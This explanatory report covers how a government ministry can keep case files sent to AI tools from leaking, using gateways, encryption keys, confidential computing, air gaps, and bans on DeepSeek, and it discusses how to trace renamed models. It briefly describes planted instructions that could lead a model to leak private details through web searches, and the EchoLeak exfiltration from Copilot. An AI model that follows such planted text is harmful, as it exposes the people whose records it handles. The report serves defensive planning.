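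Repeated assessments can also lead a supplier to improve its product. Dutch assessors found four high privacy risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft made changes. By September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) listed two medium risks and nine low ones. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), the Dutch government's supplier management office and SURF reviewed the product again in May 2026 and left their advice unchanged. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, which benefits from that conclusion, but Privacy Company had already reported the reduced risks. The two Dutch bodies assess the product and negotiate with Microsoft on behalf of many institutions, which gives them more influence than a single ministry with 2,000 staff would have.

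## Technical ways to keep data inside

The ministry can reduce its doubts about stored prompts and remote support by changing the system so that fewer companies receive readable text. The table lists seven ways to do this, starting with the one that requires the most trust in suppliers.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering gateway | Names and marked files in prompts | Anything the filter fails to recognise | Poorer answers, constant tuning |
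| Egress control | Traffic to unapproved addresses | Traffic to approved ones | Features break when addresses change |
| Private cloud tenancy | Access by other customers | Access by the cloud company | Higher price, often fewer models |
| Customer-held keys | Theft of disks and backups | Text in use | A lost key means lost files |
| Confidential computing | Access by the host's administrators | Physical attacks, flaws in the protected software | Some speed, harder repairs |
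| Self-hosting | Access by the model's developer and host | Updates, remote support, reports from other software | Machines and specialist staff |
| Full air gap | Every network path out | People, portable drives, support files | Online features, quick updates |

The order is rough because the measures protect different things. For example, egress control can stop a crash report from leaving the network, but customer-held keys have no effect on it.

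### Gateways and egress control

A filtering gateway is a server between the application and the model endpoint. It replaces names and case numbers with codes, refuses documents with certain markings and forwards the rest. The AI developer sees "Person 7" instead of a name, and the gateway restores the real name when the answer comes back. A gateway can recognise a passport number by its format, but it will probably miss "the only dentist in the village", which also identifies someone. If two letters spell an applicant's name differently, the gateway may assign two codes, leading the model to treat one applicant as two people. If the gateway logs what passes through, the ministry has another store of prompts to protect.

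Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. Administrators usually block everything except a list of approved addresses. This stops a software library from reporting to its maker, or an AI tool's answer from loading a picture from an attacker's server. It does not stop data going to an address on the list, which is how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot. Someone also has to maintain the list, because suppliers change their addresses and staff will see a missing entry as a broken product.

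Both measures work only on data that passes through them. The casework product assembles its prompts on servers that the supplier rents, so the caseworker's request would pass through a gateway in the ministry's building, but the case file sent to the AI developer would not. The ministry would need the supplier to route prompts through a gateway the ministry controls and to apply egress rules on the supplier's servers. Unless the supplier agrees, the ministry's firewall mainly limits what leaves staff devices.

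### A separate cloud for the Strategic Defence Review

In a private tenancy, a cloud company reserves part of its cloud for one customer. The company's administrators still run the machines, and because software usually separates customers, the customer may share physical machines with others unless it pays for its own. If the tenancy has its own copy of the model, other customers cannot test guesses against a shared cache, and a configuration mistake is less likely to expose the system to the internet.

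Britain used a system of this kind for its Strategic Defence Review, a study of the country's defence policy by three outside reviewers. In October 2024 a defence minister disclosed that AI was helping the review team analyse more than 8,000 responses, about 2.2 million words, from over 1,700 people and organisations, including serving members of the armed forces, defence companies and allies.

Army Technology, a trade publication, asked about the system under freedom of information law. The review's secretariat replied that the AI worked "within a segregated cloud architecture", and gave a virtual private cloud as an example. It said the system was isolated from external networks and had no direct connection to the department's other programs. It refused to disclose the AI program's name, the company that owned it or the contract's value, saying that disclosure could harm future strategy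 and operations.

The design suited the job because the responses were a small, fixed collection that officials could load once, without connecting the system to anyone's mail. At three-quarters of a word per token, they came to about 2.9 million tokens, less than 2% of what the imagined ministry sends in a day. But the secretariat did not say in its answer who administered the cloud or held its keys, and because the company's name is withheld, outsiders cannot tell which states could give the company orders. The answer is also the secretariat's own description, not the result of a test.

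### Why customer-held keys do not hide a prompt

Cloud services encrypt stored files, and some let a customer such as a ministry hold the master key, which stays in a tamper-resistant device on the ministry's premises. The service encrypts each file with a separate key, and the device encrypts that file key with the master key. To open a file, the service sends the encrypted file key to the device, which decrypts it and sends it back.

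This protects files while nobody is using them. A thief who steals a backup gets only scrambled text, and the ministry can make every stored copy unreadable at the end of a contract by destroying the master key. The device can also log each request, so officials might notice if the service asked to open 10,000 files at three in the morning. But if the device fails, the casework product stops working until someone repairs the device.

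When the caseworker asks for a summary, the service must obtain the small key, decrypt the letters in the file and put them in the prompt, because the model needs readable text. An administrator with enough access can then copy the letters from the computer's memory. The provider may also write the prompt to a log that it encrypts with its own key.

A body that plans to hold its own keys, as the Scottish Police Authority suggested, should therefore list the features that need readable text, which would include any AI assistant.

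### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to protect text while a computer processes it. WhatsApp uses it when summarising users' unread messages, which its owner, Meta, promises not to read. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how the service works.

1. The processor creates protected memory. Meta runs the service in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, on processors from the American chipmaker AMD. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never reveals to the rest of the computer. The Nvidia graphics processor that runs the model has a protected mode of its own, and the two chips encrypt what they send each other.
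2. The processor attests to the software. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its software, which would change if anyone altered a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a key unique to that chip. The user's phone checks the signature, and also checks that the internet company Cloudflare has recorded the same fingerprint in a log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
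3. The phone and the virtual machine agree on keys. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, and the signed statement covers the public one. The phone can therefore encrypt messages so that only the software it has just checked can read them. In a ministry's version, the ministry's key device could make the same checks before it released the keys to any files.
4. The virtual machine processes the messages. It decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the phone. It doesn't store the messages or keep its cached calculations after the request, so the phone sends the conversation again each time.

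Meta's engineers cannot log in to these machines while they are in service, which would remove most of the remote support that worried the ministry. Attestation also makes promises about data retention easier to check, because researchers can examine the software behind a fingerprint and see whether it stores anything. MiniMax's customers had no way to do this. Meta says it will release its programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

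Some data still leaves the protected machines. Meta receives log entries that match an approved list, and metrics such as error counts and memory use. The model can also start a web search to get current information. The search query goes to Meta and then to a search engine in readable form. Each query can hold up to 100 characters, and the model can send up to five per request. Users can turn web search off.

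Meta also states that planted instructions cannot expose messages to outsiders, because features built on the system do not share data with anyone. This is hard to reconcile with web search, since a misled model could presumably put private details into its searches, and 500 characters is enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. Meta cites the risk of planted instructions as one reason for the limit of five.

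### What auditors found before the launch

The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference service before Meta launched it and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

In one case, the virtual machine loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used that file to add a program that copied every message to another server, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. In another case, nothing in the signed statement showed that it was new. An attacker who broke into one machine once could have saved its statement and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and received messages from phones that trusted it. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in each statement.

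Meta fixed 16 of the issues before the launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits blamed the way Meta had built the service, not confidential computing itself, and expects other services to contain similar mistakes. Several of these flaws would have let an attacker pass the attestation check, so a ministry should ask a supplier for an independent audit as well as a valid attestation.

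The loss of speed is modest if engineers set the system up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, the graphics processor that Meta uses. At that rate, a service that needs 20 servers would need one or two more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software left unchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, so they have a reason to favour the lower figure, though they published both.

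The newer processors also encrypt the direct links between graphics processors, which are unencrypted on the H100's generation. A large model relies on these links because it has to run on several processors at once. Meta considers the unencrypted links hard to tap.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area where confidential computing takes place. The paper *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a device between a server's memory and its processor to record the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled result, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys from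 them.

Researchers extracted the key used for attestation on Intel's processors, which let them produce a valid attestation for a program running with no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. A ministry that relied on attestation alone could have sent its case files to a machine whose owner was reading them.

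The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier research. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older generation of Intel servers, and Intel notes that both also require direct access to the hardware.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update could not change the memory encryption in its current processors.

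Many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the company that runs the data centre, which has the physical access and control that the attack needs. The manufacturers' position is reasonable if the customer does trust that company. Confidential computing protects well against a curious engineer or an intruder with a stolen login, but less well against a cloud company acting on a state's orders. These were researchers' demonstrations, and none of the three notices mentions a theft from a real customer.

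Some attacks may not need physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper's claim that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data by watching how a protected machine uses parts of the processor it shares with other programs. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance, which leaves the job to them.

Operators can make physical attacks harder by accepting only processors they know are in a secure building. Meta added such controls after the audit. Apple runs some of its AI features on Intel processors in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of every machine in the service. Apple also requires attestation from two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to impersonate one of these components.

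WhatsApp also makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's messages to a machine the attacker controls. Users' phones connect through another company's relay, which hides their identity while the system picks a machine. A ministry might lose this protection if it rents machines that serve nobody else, because an attacker in the data centre would know exactly which machines to open.

### Self-hosting and air gaps

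A ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own building has physical control of the machines, so it does not need to hide text from their operator. But it needs enough machines to handle its workload. If the ministry's 180 million tokens a day arrive over eight hours, its servers must read an average of 6,250 tokens a second, and more at busy times. It also needs people who can repair the system at short notice. If it pays a supplier to do this remotely, data could again leave through the supplier's connection.

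An air gap goes further by removing every connection to outside networks. Google sells a version of its cloud for this, called Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. After Google inspects the customer's building, a hardware company delivers the servers in racks. The system needs no connection to Google. A "connected" version can also run on customers' premises, so a buyer told only that a product is "on-premises" should ask whether it is air-gapped.

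The US Defense Department cleared Google's air-gapped cloud product for secret data in May 2025, according to Palmer (2025), a Google vice president. The clearance covers an AI search tool, among other services, according to Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* relays a report that the two sides were discussing how to add Google's Gemini models and more processors to run them.

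On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). By September, military users of Palantir's Maven system were working with models from OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk more than six months earlier, so replacing a model on closed networks can evidently be slow.

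A classified network does not necessarily keep the supplier out. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, uses OpenAI's own safety systems and keeps security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". Cleared staff are a much smaller risk than unknown engineers abroad, but a buyer would still want to know what the cleared staff can read.

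Restricted systems also tend to lack features. An American official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which could not read the official's inbox, build agents or connect to other programs. This is one person's estimate, and the department was already training some sailors to build agents in July. But most of the missing features would create new paths for data to leave, so a ministry that closes those paths should expect similar complaints. Some officials may respond by using their own accounts at home, which would be worse.

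### How updates go in and logs come out

An isolated system still needs security fixes. Google's *Update and patch device* describes how to update a smaller, portable version of its air-gapped cloud. An administrator downloads the update and a list of its software components to an ordinary laptop, then checks Google's digital signature. They copy the files to a USB drive, carry it to the isolated system and check the signature again before installing anything. The update can replace almost everything, including the operating systems and the software in the network switch.

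A flaw that Google included by mistake would pass both signature checks. Malicious code in an update would have no connection through which to send data, but it could write files to the USB drive, which would carry them to the laptop when someone plugged it back in. To prevent this, a careful ministry would use each drive in one direction only. Fixes also arrive later than they would online, though the delay matters less when outsiders cannot reach the system.

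Logs leave the site when something breaks and the local staff can't repair it. Google's *Supportability* describes a tool that collects the relevant logs and settings in one file and hides sensitive words such as usernames, network addresses and customers' names. Google supplies a standard list of words to hide, which the customer can extend. The tool reports everything it has hidden and warns of anything sensitive that may remain. Staff can inspect the file before they ask permission to share it with Google. For a hardware fault, the supplier of the servers may also receive logs and the machine's exact location, or send an engineer to the building.

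Google's tool removes only the words on its list, so an applicant's name in an error message would probably get through unless somebody had added it. Meta's log filter for WhatsApp blocks any entry that does not match an approved pattern. This is safer, but it can also block an entry that an engineer needs for a repair. For a system full of case files, the ministry should probably prefer Meta's approach and accept slower repairs.

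### Two designs for the ministry

Suppose the ministry considers two designs. In the first, it keeps the hosted casework product, but the supplier moves it to a private tenancy, blocks connections to outside addresses that are not on an approved list, and encrypts stored files with the ministry's keys. The product sends prompts to a model that runs under confidential computing. In the second, the ministry installs the casework product and an open-weight model on its own machines, with no outside connection.

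| Channel | Protected hosted service | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Casework supplier can read them; AI developer and its host should not be able to | Stay inside |
| Stored prompts and logs | Casework supplier's logs, approved log entries from the model | Support files that staff release |
| Telemetry and crash reports | Reports to approved addresses | None |
| Browser extensions | Whatever the ministry's laptops let out | None, for lack of a connection |
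| Connectors | Mail and files that the tokens cover | None to outside services |
| Search index | Readable to the casework supplier while in use | Stays inside |
| Remote support | Casework supplier's engineers | Visiting engineers only |
| Size and timing of traffic | Visible to network companies | Visible only on lines between offices |

The hosted design still sends 180 million tokens a day to the model, but the AI developer should no longer hold 5.4 billion tokens in storage. The casework supplier is now the main weakness, because its product has to open the files and assemble the prompts. The supplier could run the whole product under confidential computing too, but its engineers would then lose the logins they use for repairs, and auditors would have far more software to check than in a service that only runs a model.

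The air-gapped design closes more paths but fits the ministry's work badly. Citizens apply through a website and expect a reply, so staff would have to bring every application across the gap and take every decision letter out. The supplier also may not sell a version that the ministry can install. Data can still leave in the letters, because the air gap will not stop the assistant from copying a detail from one applicant's file into another's letter. A caseworker has to notice the error before posting the letter.

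The ministry could divide the work between the isolated system and the protected hosted service. If appeals make up a tenth of the requests and only they go to the isolated system, it would process 18 million tokens a day and need far fewer machines. The hosted service would process the other 162 million. An intruder who got into the hosted service could not search both sets of files at once. Caseworkers would also lose that ability, which would slow some of them down.

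## Bans, exclusion orders and the problem of finding hidden models

The imagined ministry could choose its own controls for the document assistant, but a government can also ban a supplier across all its departments. In October 2026 the United States published an order to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from civilian agencies, including other companies' products built on its models. To carry out such an order, agencies first have to find those products.

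### From antivirus software to AI

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and often sends suspicious ones to its maker. The department feared that the Russian government could exploit this access. A month later, Kaspersky acknowledged that in 2014 its software had copied source code for secret American hacking tools from a home computer. The company said it had deleted the code and shared it with nobody.

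The directive gave agencies 30 days to find the products and 90 days to start removing them. It did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress closed that gap in December 2017 with a ban on anything Kaspersky had developed, in whole or in part.

In 2018 Congress went further with five Chinese companies, including the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Since August 2019, agencies have not been allowed to buy systems that depend on the companies' equipment. Since August 2020, they have also not been allowed to sign contracts with firms that use that equipment, even if only for other customers.

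Congress had to name the companies in both of these laws. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets officials issue such bans themselves through a five-step process. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Act back to the Kaspersky directive. An exclusion order under the Act bars agencies from buying a named source's products, and a removal order makes them take out the ones they already have.

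1. A federal agency or an outsider reports that a supplier or product may endanger national security.
2. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments, reviews public and secret information and makes a recommendation.
3. The Council notifies the company, which has 30 days to argue against it.
4. One of three officials decides whether to issue an order. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS covers civilian agencies, the Defense Department covers its own, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies.
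5. Agencies and their contractors carry out the order. The company can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days of being notified.

The first order the government published under the Act barred Acronis, a Swiss cyber security company, from intelligence contracts and systems. It took effect on 11 July 2025 and appeared on the government's contracting website on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). American companies can also be excluded. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) described an order under the Act as the Pentagon's broadest available power.

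### The defence ban

In section 1532 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress gave the Defense Department 30 days to exclude and remove "covered" AI from its systems and devices. The section names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and extends to companies that High Flyer owns or supports. It also provides for excluding AI developed by other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

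Contractors may not use covered AI in their work for the department. A contractor therefore may not use a DeepSeek model to draft a report for the Pentagon, but it can probably use the same model to summarise its own staff newsletter. The Huawei rule is broader and also covers use unrelated to government work. The department can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, testing and mission-critical work.

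### The DeepSeek order

The DHS order for civilian agencies is dated 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only on 20 October, when the department published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order after reviewing the Council's recommendation and evidence. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the text.

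A US order requires federal civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to delete their products from approved purchase lists and online government shops. Agencies must also remove the products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most closely held intelligence. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

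DHS gives several reasons for the ban. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state's cyber and intelligence agencies have broad legal authority to access private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal details when someone opens an account and may track the user's device. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the department's warning that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC", and that China could combine this data with public information to produce intelligence on Americans or government programmes. DHS also says the models may contain malware or other security flaws, and that researchers found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

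All but one of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. The sources that Bot Mutiny lists from the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy and NowSecure's analysis of the app. They are good evidence for keeping the app off officials' phones, but much weaker evidence against running a copy of the model on an American server, which NowSecure recommended as an alternative. Only the warning about malware in the models clearly applies to such a copy, and only if the download includes code as well as numbers.

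An agency that wants to keep a product can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and propose other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects each request in writing. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If they began on 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. DHS presumably sent the order to agencies in July, but a software supplier that first read about it in October might have had no time left to help a customer apply.

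Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. These voluntary steps would work best against the app, whose traffic goes to known addresses. They would probably not reveal a product that sends prompts to an American host running DeepSeek's model, because that traffic looks like any other traffic to the host.

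China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Neither the notice nor TechCrunch's report on the order, which Bot Mutiny summarises, included a response from DeepSeek.

### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers

The published accounts of the order do not define "implementation". Woollacott takes the ban to cover any technology built using DeepSeek's models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, the AI researchers Brand and Lambert (2026) think it is unclear whether the order covers fine-tuned models or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The table applies the order's wording to six kinds of product.

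| Product | Does text reach DeepSeek? | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or its service for developers | Yes | Yes |
| Casework software that sends prompts to DeepSeek's service | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's original model on an American company's servers | No, unless the host forwards it | Almost certainly |
| A fine-tuned copy on American servers | No, unless the host forwards it | Probably |
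| A different model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers | No | Unclear |
| A program that a developer wrote with DeepSeek's help | No | Unclear |

In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Nearly all the numbers in the model still derive from DeepSeek's work, so "developed using" easily fits it. It would be odd to read the order as banning the original on an American server but allowing an edited version that an agency would find harder to recognise.

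Models trained on DeepSeek's answers are a harder case. Brand and Lambert say that the American chipmaker Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its own Nemotron models, and ask whether the order bans those too. Read literally, it might, because Nvidia had to run a DeepSeek model to produce the training text, and that model is arguably an implementation. But a Nemotron model contains none of DeepSeek's weights and doesn't contact DeepSeek's servers. It might have learned unwanted behaviour from DeepSeek's answers, but DHS does not mention that risk in the passages that Bot Mutiny and Woollacott quote. DHS could settle the question by publishing a definition.

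The order could even affect American models with no DeepSeek training. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the serving software it uses to run its own models. Brand and Lambert expect hosting companies to adopt it quickly because it is probably much more efficient than the free alternatives. DeepInfer is a DeepSeek product, and serving software, unlike weights, can open network connections. A host that used it to run models for an agency would probably breach the order. The agency might never know, because customers rarely ask what serving software a host uses.

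Contractors also can't be sure what counts as using a banned product. A standard contract clause forbids them to provide or use one in performing a federal contract, and requires them to check the government's contracting website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. But the rules do not define "use", according to a legal analysis of the Acronis order in the National Law Review. Suppose a contractor's programmer asks a DeepSeek model to explain an error message while building an agency's website. A cautious contractor would treat that as use, but could do so only if it knew which model its programming tools were running.

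### Bans in other countries

Australia acted much earlier, on 4 February 2025, when the Department of Home Affairs directed federal bodies to find and remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from all government systems and devices, block their future use, and report when they had finished. The minister, Tony Burke, said the decision was based on risk, not the company's country. The direction's list fits an app or a website well, but it is less clear how it applies to a fine-tuned copy of the model inside an Australian company's software.

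South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers that February over its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Evidence supporting the restriction came two months later, when the country's privacy regulator confirmed that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance company.

In July 2025 the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products and online services from state administration on the advice of its cyber security agency. The agency's warning does not cover open-weight DeepSeek models that an organisation runs locally with no contact with the company's servers. In effect, the Czech restriction is limited to uses that could send text to DeepSeek, whereas the American order covers any model the company made. A Czech office could therefore keep a local copy that an American civilian agency would have to remove.

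China also limits foreign technology in its state bodies, mostly through purchasing rules. Guidance from late 2023 steers government offices away from computers with American processors or Microsoft's Windows and towards approved domestic products. Chinese offices have few official subscriptions to American AI to remove, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve mainland China. But the Ministry of State Security's warning about relay services showed that Chinese officials, like American ones, worry about text crossing a border to a rival's servers and have trouble finding out who is sending it.

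### Why agencies struggle to find the models

AI models are harder to find than Huawei's equipment, which had a maker's label and stood in a known place, because a model is a file that anyone can copy, rename and alter. Companies may change and sell DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, under its MIT licence. They must keep DeepSeek's copyright notice when they pass on copies, but a company that runs the model on its own servers sends customers only the model's answers, so they may never see the notice.

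Suppose a hosting company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model for legal writing and calls it LexWriter. The imagined ministry's casework supplier rents LexWriter and sells it to the ministry as "Smart Summary". The ministry's contract mentions only Smart Summary, and the supplier may believe that it uses no Chinese AI. A search of the ministry's computers for DeepSeek would find nothing, because the model runs on the hosting company's machines.

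In March 2026 Anysphere, the American maker of the popular code editor Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. A user noticed Kimi's name in an identifier that the software was sending, and Anysphere then confirmed the origin. If Anysphere had changed the identifier, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell where the model came from.

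The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China investigated three companies for their joint report of November 2026: Anysphere, the rental platform Airbnb, and the delivery company DoorDash. The committees requested documents, examined the companies' own evaluations of the models, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers.

The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose the models because they cost little, are easy to adapt and perform almost as well as the best American ones. The committees also concluded that Beijing is deliberately promoting open-weight models to make other countries depend on them, and that the models can have security flaws that ordinary tests miss.

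The report's main comparison is with Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

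The argument about tracing is convincing, and Cursor illustrates it well. The cost comparison is weaker. Replacing Huawei equipment meant sending workers to thousands of radio masts, while software that can call several developers' models may need only new settings and a round of testing. The committees say that replacing a model can take months, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Anthropic's models. That is expensive, but not on the scale of rebuilding phone networks. The report is also a political document by two Republican chairmen, part of its evidence is in a classified annex, and the three companies it examined are not public bodies. It does not establish how many Chinese models federal agencies are running.

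One part of the committees' advice is headed "Know What Is Running". The committees also want the government to build up American open-weight models, share information about threats, penalise Chinese developers for copying American models, and work with allies. The Record reported that they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This exclusion would cover far more products than the DeepSeek order, so agencies would need better ways to find them.

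### A list of ingredients

One such way is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software components inside a product. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether a product contains a flawed library. An accurate list for the invented Smart Summary feature might look like this.

| Entry | Supplier's answer | Use to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
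| Model | LexWriter, version 3 | Shows when the supplier changes models |
| Base model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Reveals that an exclusion order may apply |
| Training data | 40,000 legal letters, some written by another model | Reveals training on a banned model's answers |
| File fingerprint | A long code calculated from the model file | Shows whether anyone has altered the file |
| Serving software | vLLM, with version number | Shows which telemetry to turn off |
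| Host | Company name and country | Shows who can read prompts and which states can compel it |

The second row would have made the ministry's search unnecessary. If every supplier provided a complete list of this kind, a government could check thousands of products against a new order in an afternoon.

Two widely used standards already have fields for this information. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023 and lets a supplier record which component another one came from. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024. Hugging Face has a similar field for the base model. Suppliers can use the standards now, but the standards only define the list's format. Neither requires a supplier to produce a list, and a supplier that does produce one can leave many of the fields blank.

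The list also depends on what each company in the chain knows and admits. If the host wrongly tells the casework supplier that it trained LexWriter itself, the supplier will repeat the claim in good faith. The file fingerprint does not help the ministry catch this, because fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. If the model runs on the host's machines, the ministry has no file to check.

### Testing a model for its origin

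The simplest way to identify a hidden model is to ask it who made it, but the answer is unreliable. A supplier can tell the model in its standing instructions to give another name. Models also pick up other models' names from their training text. When DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, it often identified itself as ChatGPT.

Asking a model about subjects that Beijing censors is not a much better way to identify it. A test for evasive answers would miss R1 1776, because Perplexity trained the evasions out. It could also flag the wrong model, because Mistral's own model repeated Beijing's position on Xinjiang when Mendès France questioned it in Chinese.

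Token counts are a better clue to which model a service uses. Each family of models has its own list of tokens, and a developer who fine-tunes a model almost always keeps the list, because changing it would mean retraining much of the model. A rare Chinese phrase might be three tokens in one family and eight in another. A tester can send a few dozen odd phrases, note how many tokens the service charges for each, and compare the pattern with known models. This works only where the service reveals its counts, which a feature like Smart Summary would not normally do. A match also identifies only the token list, which another developer may have borrowed for its own model.

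Statistical comparison of answers needs less cooperation. In 2025 Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a suspect model chose the same next token as its possible parent more often than unrelated models did. On more than 600 models they detected 80% to 90% of the copies, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were copies. But the largest model they tested had 4 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The casework product would also add its own instructions and retrieved passages to each question, which would make comparison harder. An agency could use such a test to choose which suppliers to question, but cancelling a contract on that result alone would be risky.

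Testers who have the model file can compare its weights directly with those of a known model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy remains very similar to the original. Developers can still dispute the findings. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that parts of a Huawei model matched one of Alibaba's Qwen models with a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Huawei denied that it had built its model from another company's.

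A model's weights can retain traces of the values they held before training began. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, examined the weights of models from four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. The lab's analysts recovered these traces, then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China, and the analysts confirmed two of those matches on real Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same developers matched an older generation of chips.

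The researchers were trying to identify chips, not renamed models, and they accept that the match does not prove that the developers also did the training on Blackwell. But if traces of the starting values survive a full training run, they would presumably survive fine-tuning, which changes the model far less. An agency could then ask a supplier to submit its model file to a trusted laboratory, which would compare it with files from banned developers. This would reveal a fine-tuned copy, but not a Nemotron-style model that had only learned from DeepSeek's answers, because such a model has its own starting values.

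### Are bans by origin worth it?

The best argument for a ban is that buyers cannot check what happens on a supplier's servers. The Scottish Police Authority could not even get a list of countries from Microsoft. Few agencies can do what NowSecure or Dragos did, and none can observe a secret order from Chinese intelligence. A ban spares hundreds of agencies from trying to make these checks. DeepSeek is also easy to replace, since other developers offer models of similar quality, so agencies lose little if the fear is exaggerated. An early ban also costs less than a late one, as the Huawei programme showed.

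For DeepSeek's app and online service, this argument seems sufficient, given the South Korean regulator's findings and the reach of Chinese intelligence law.

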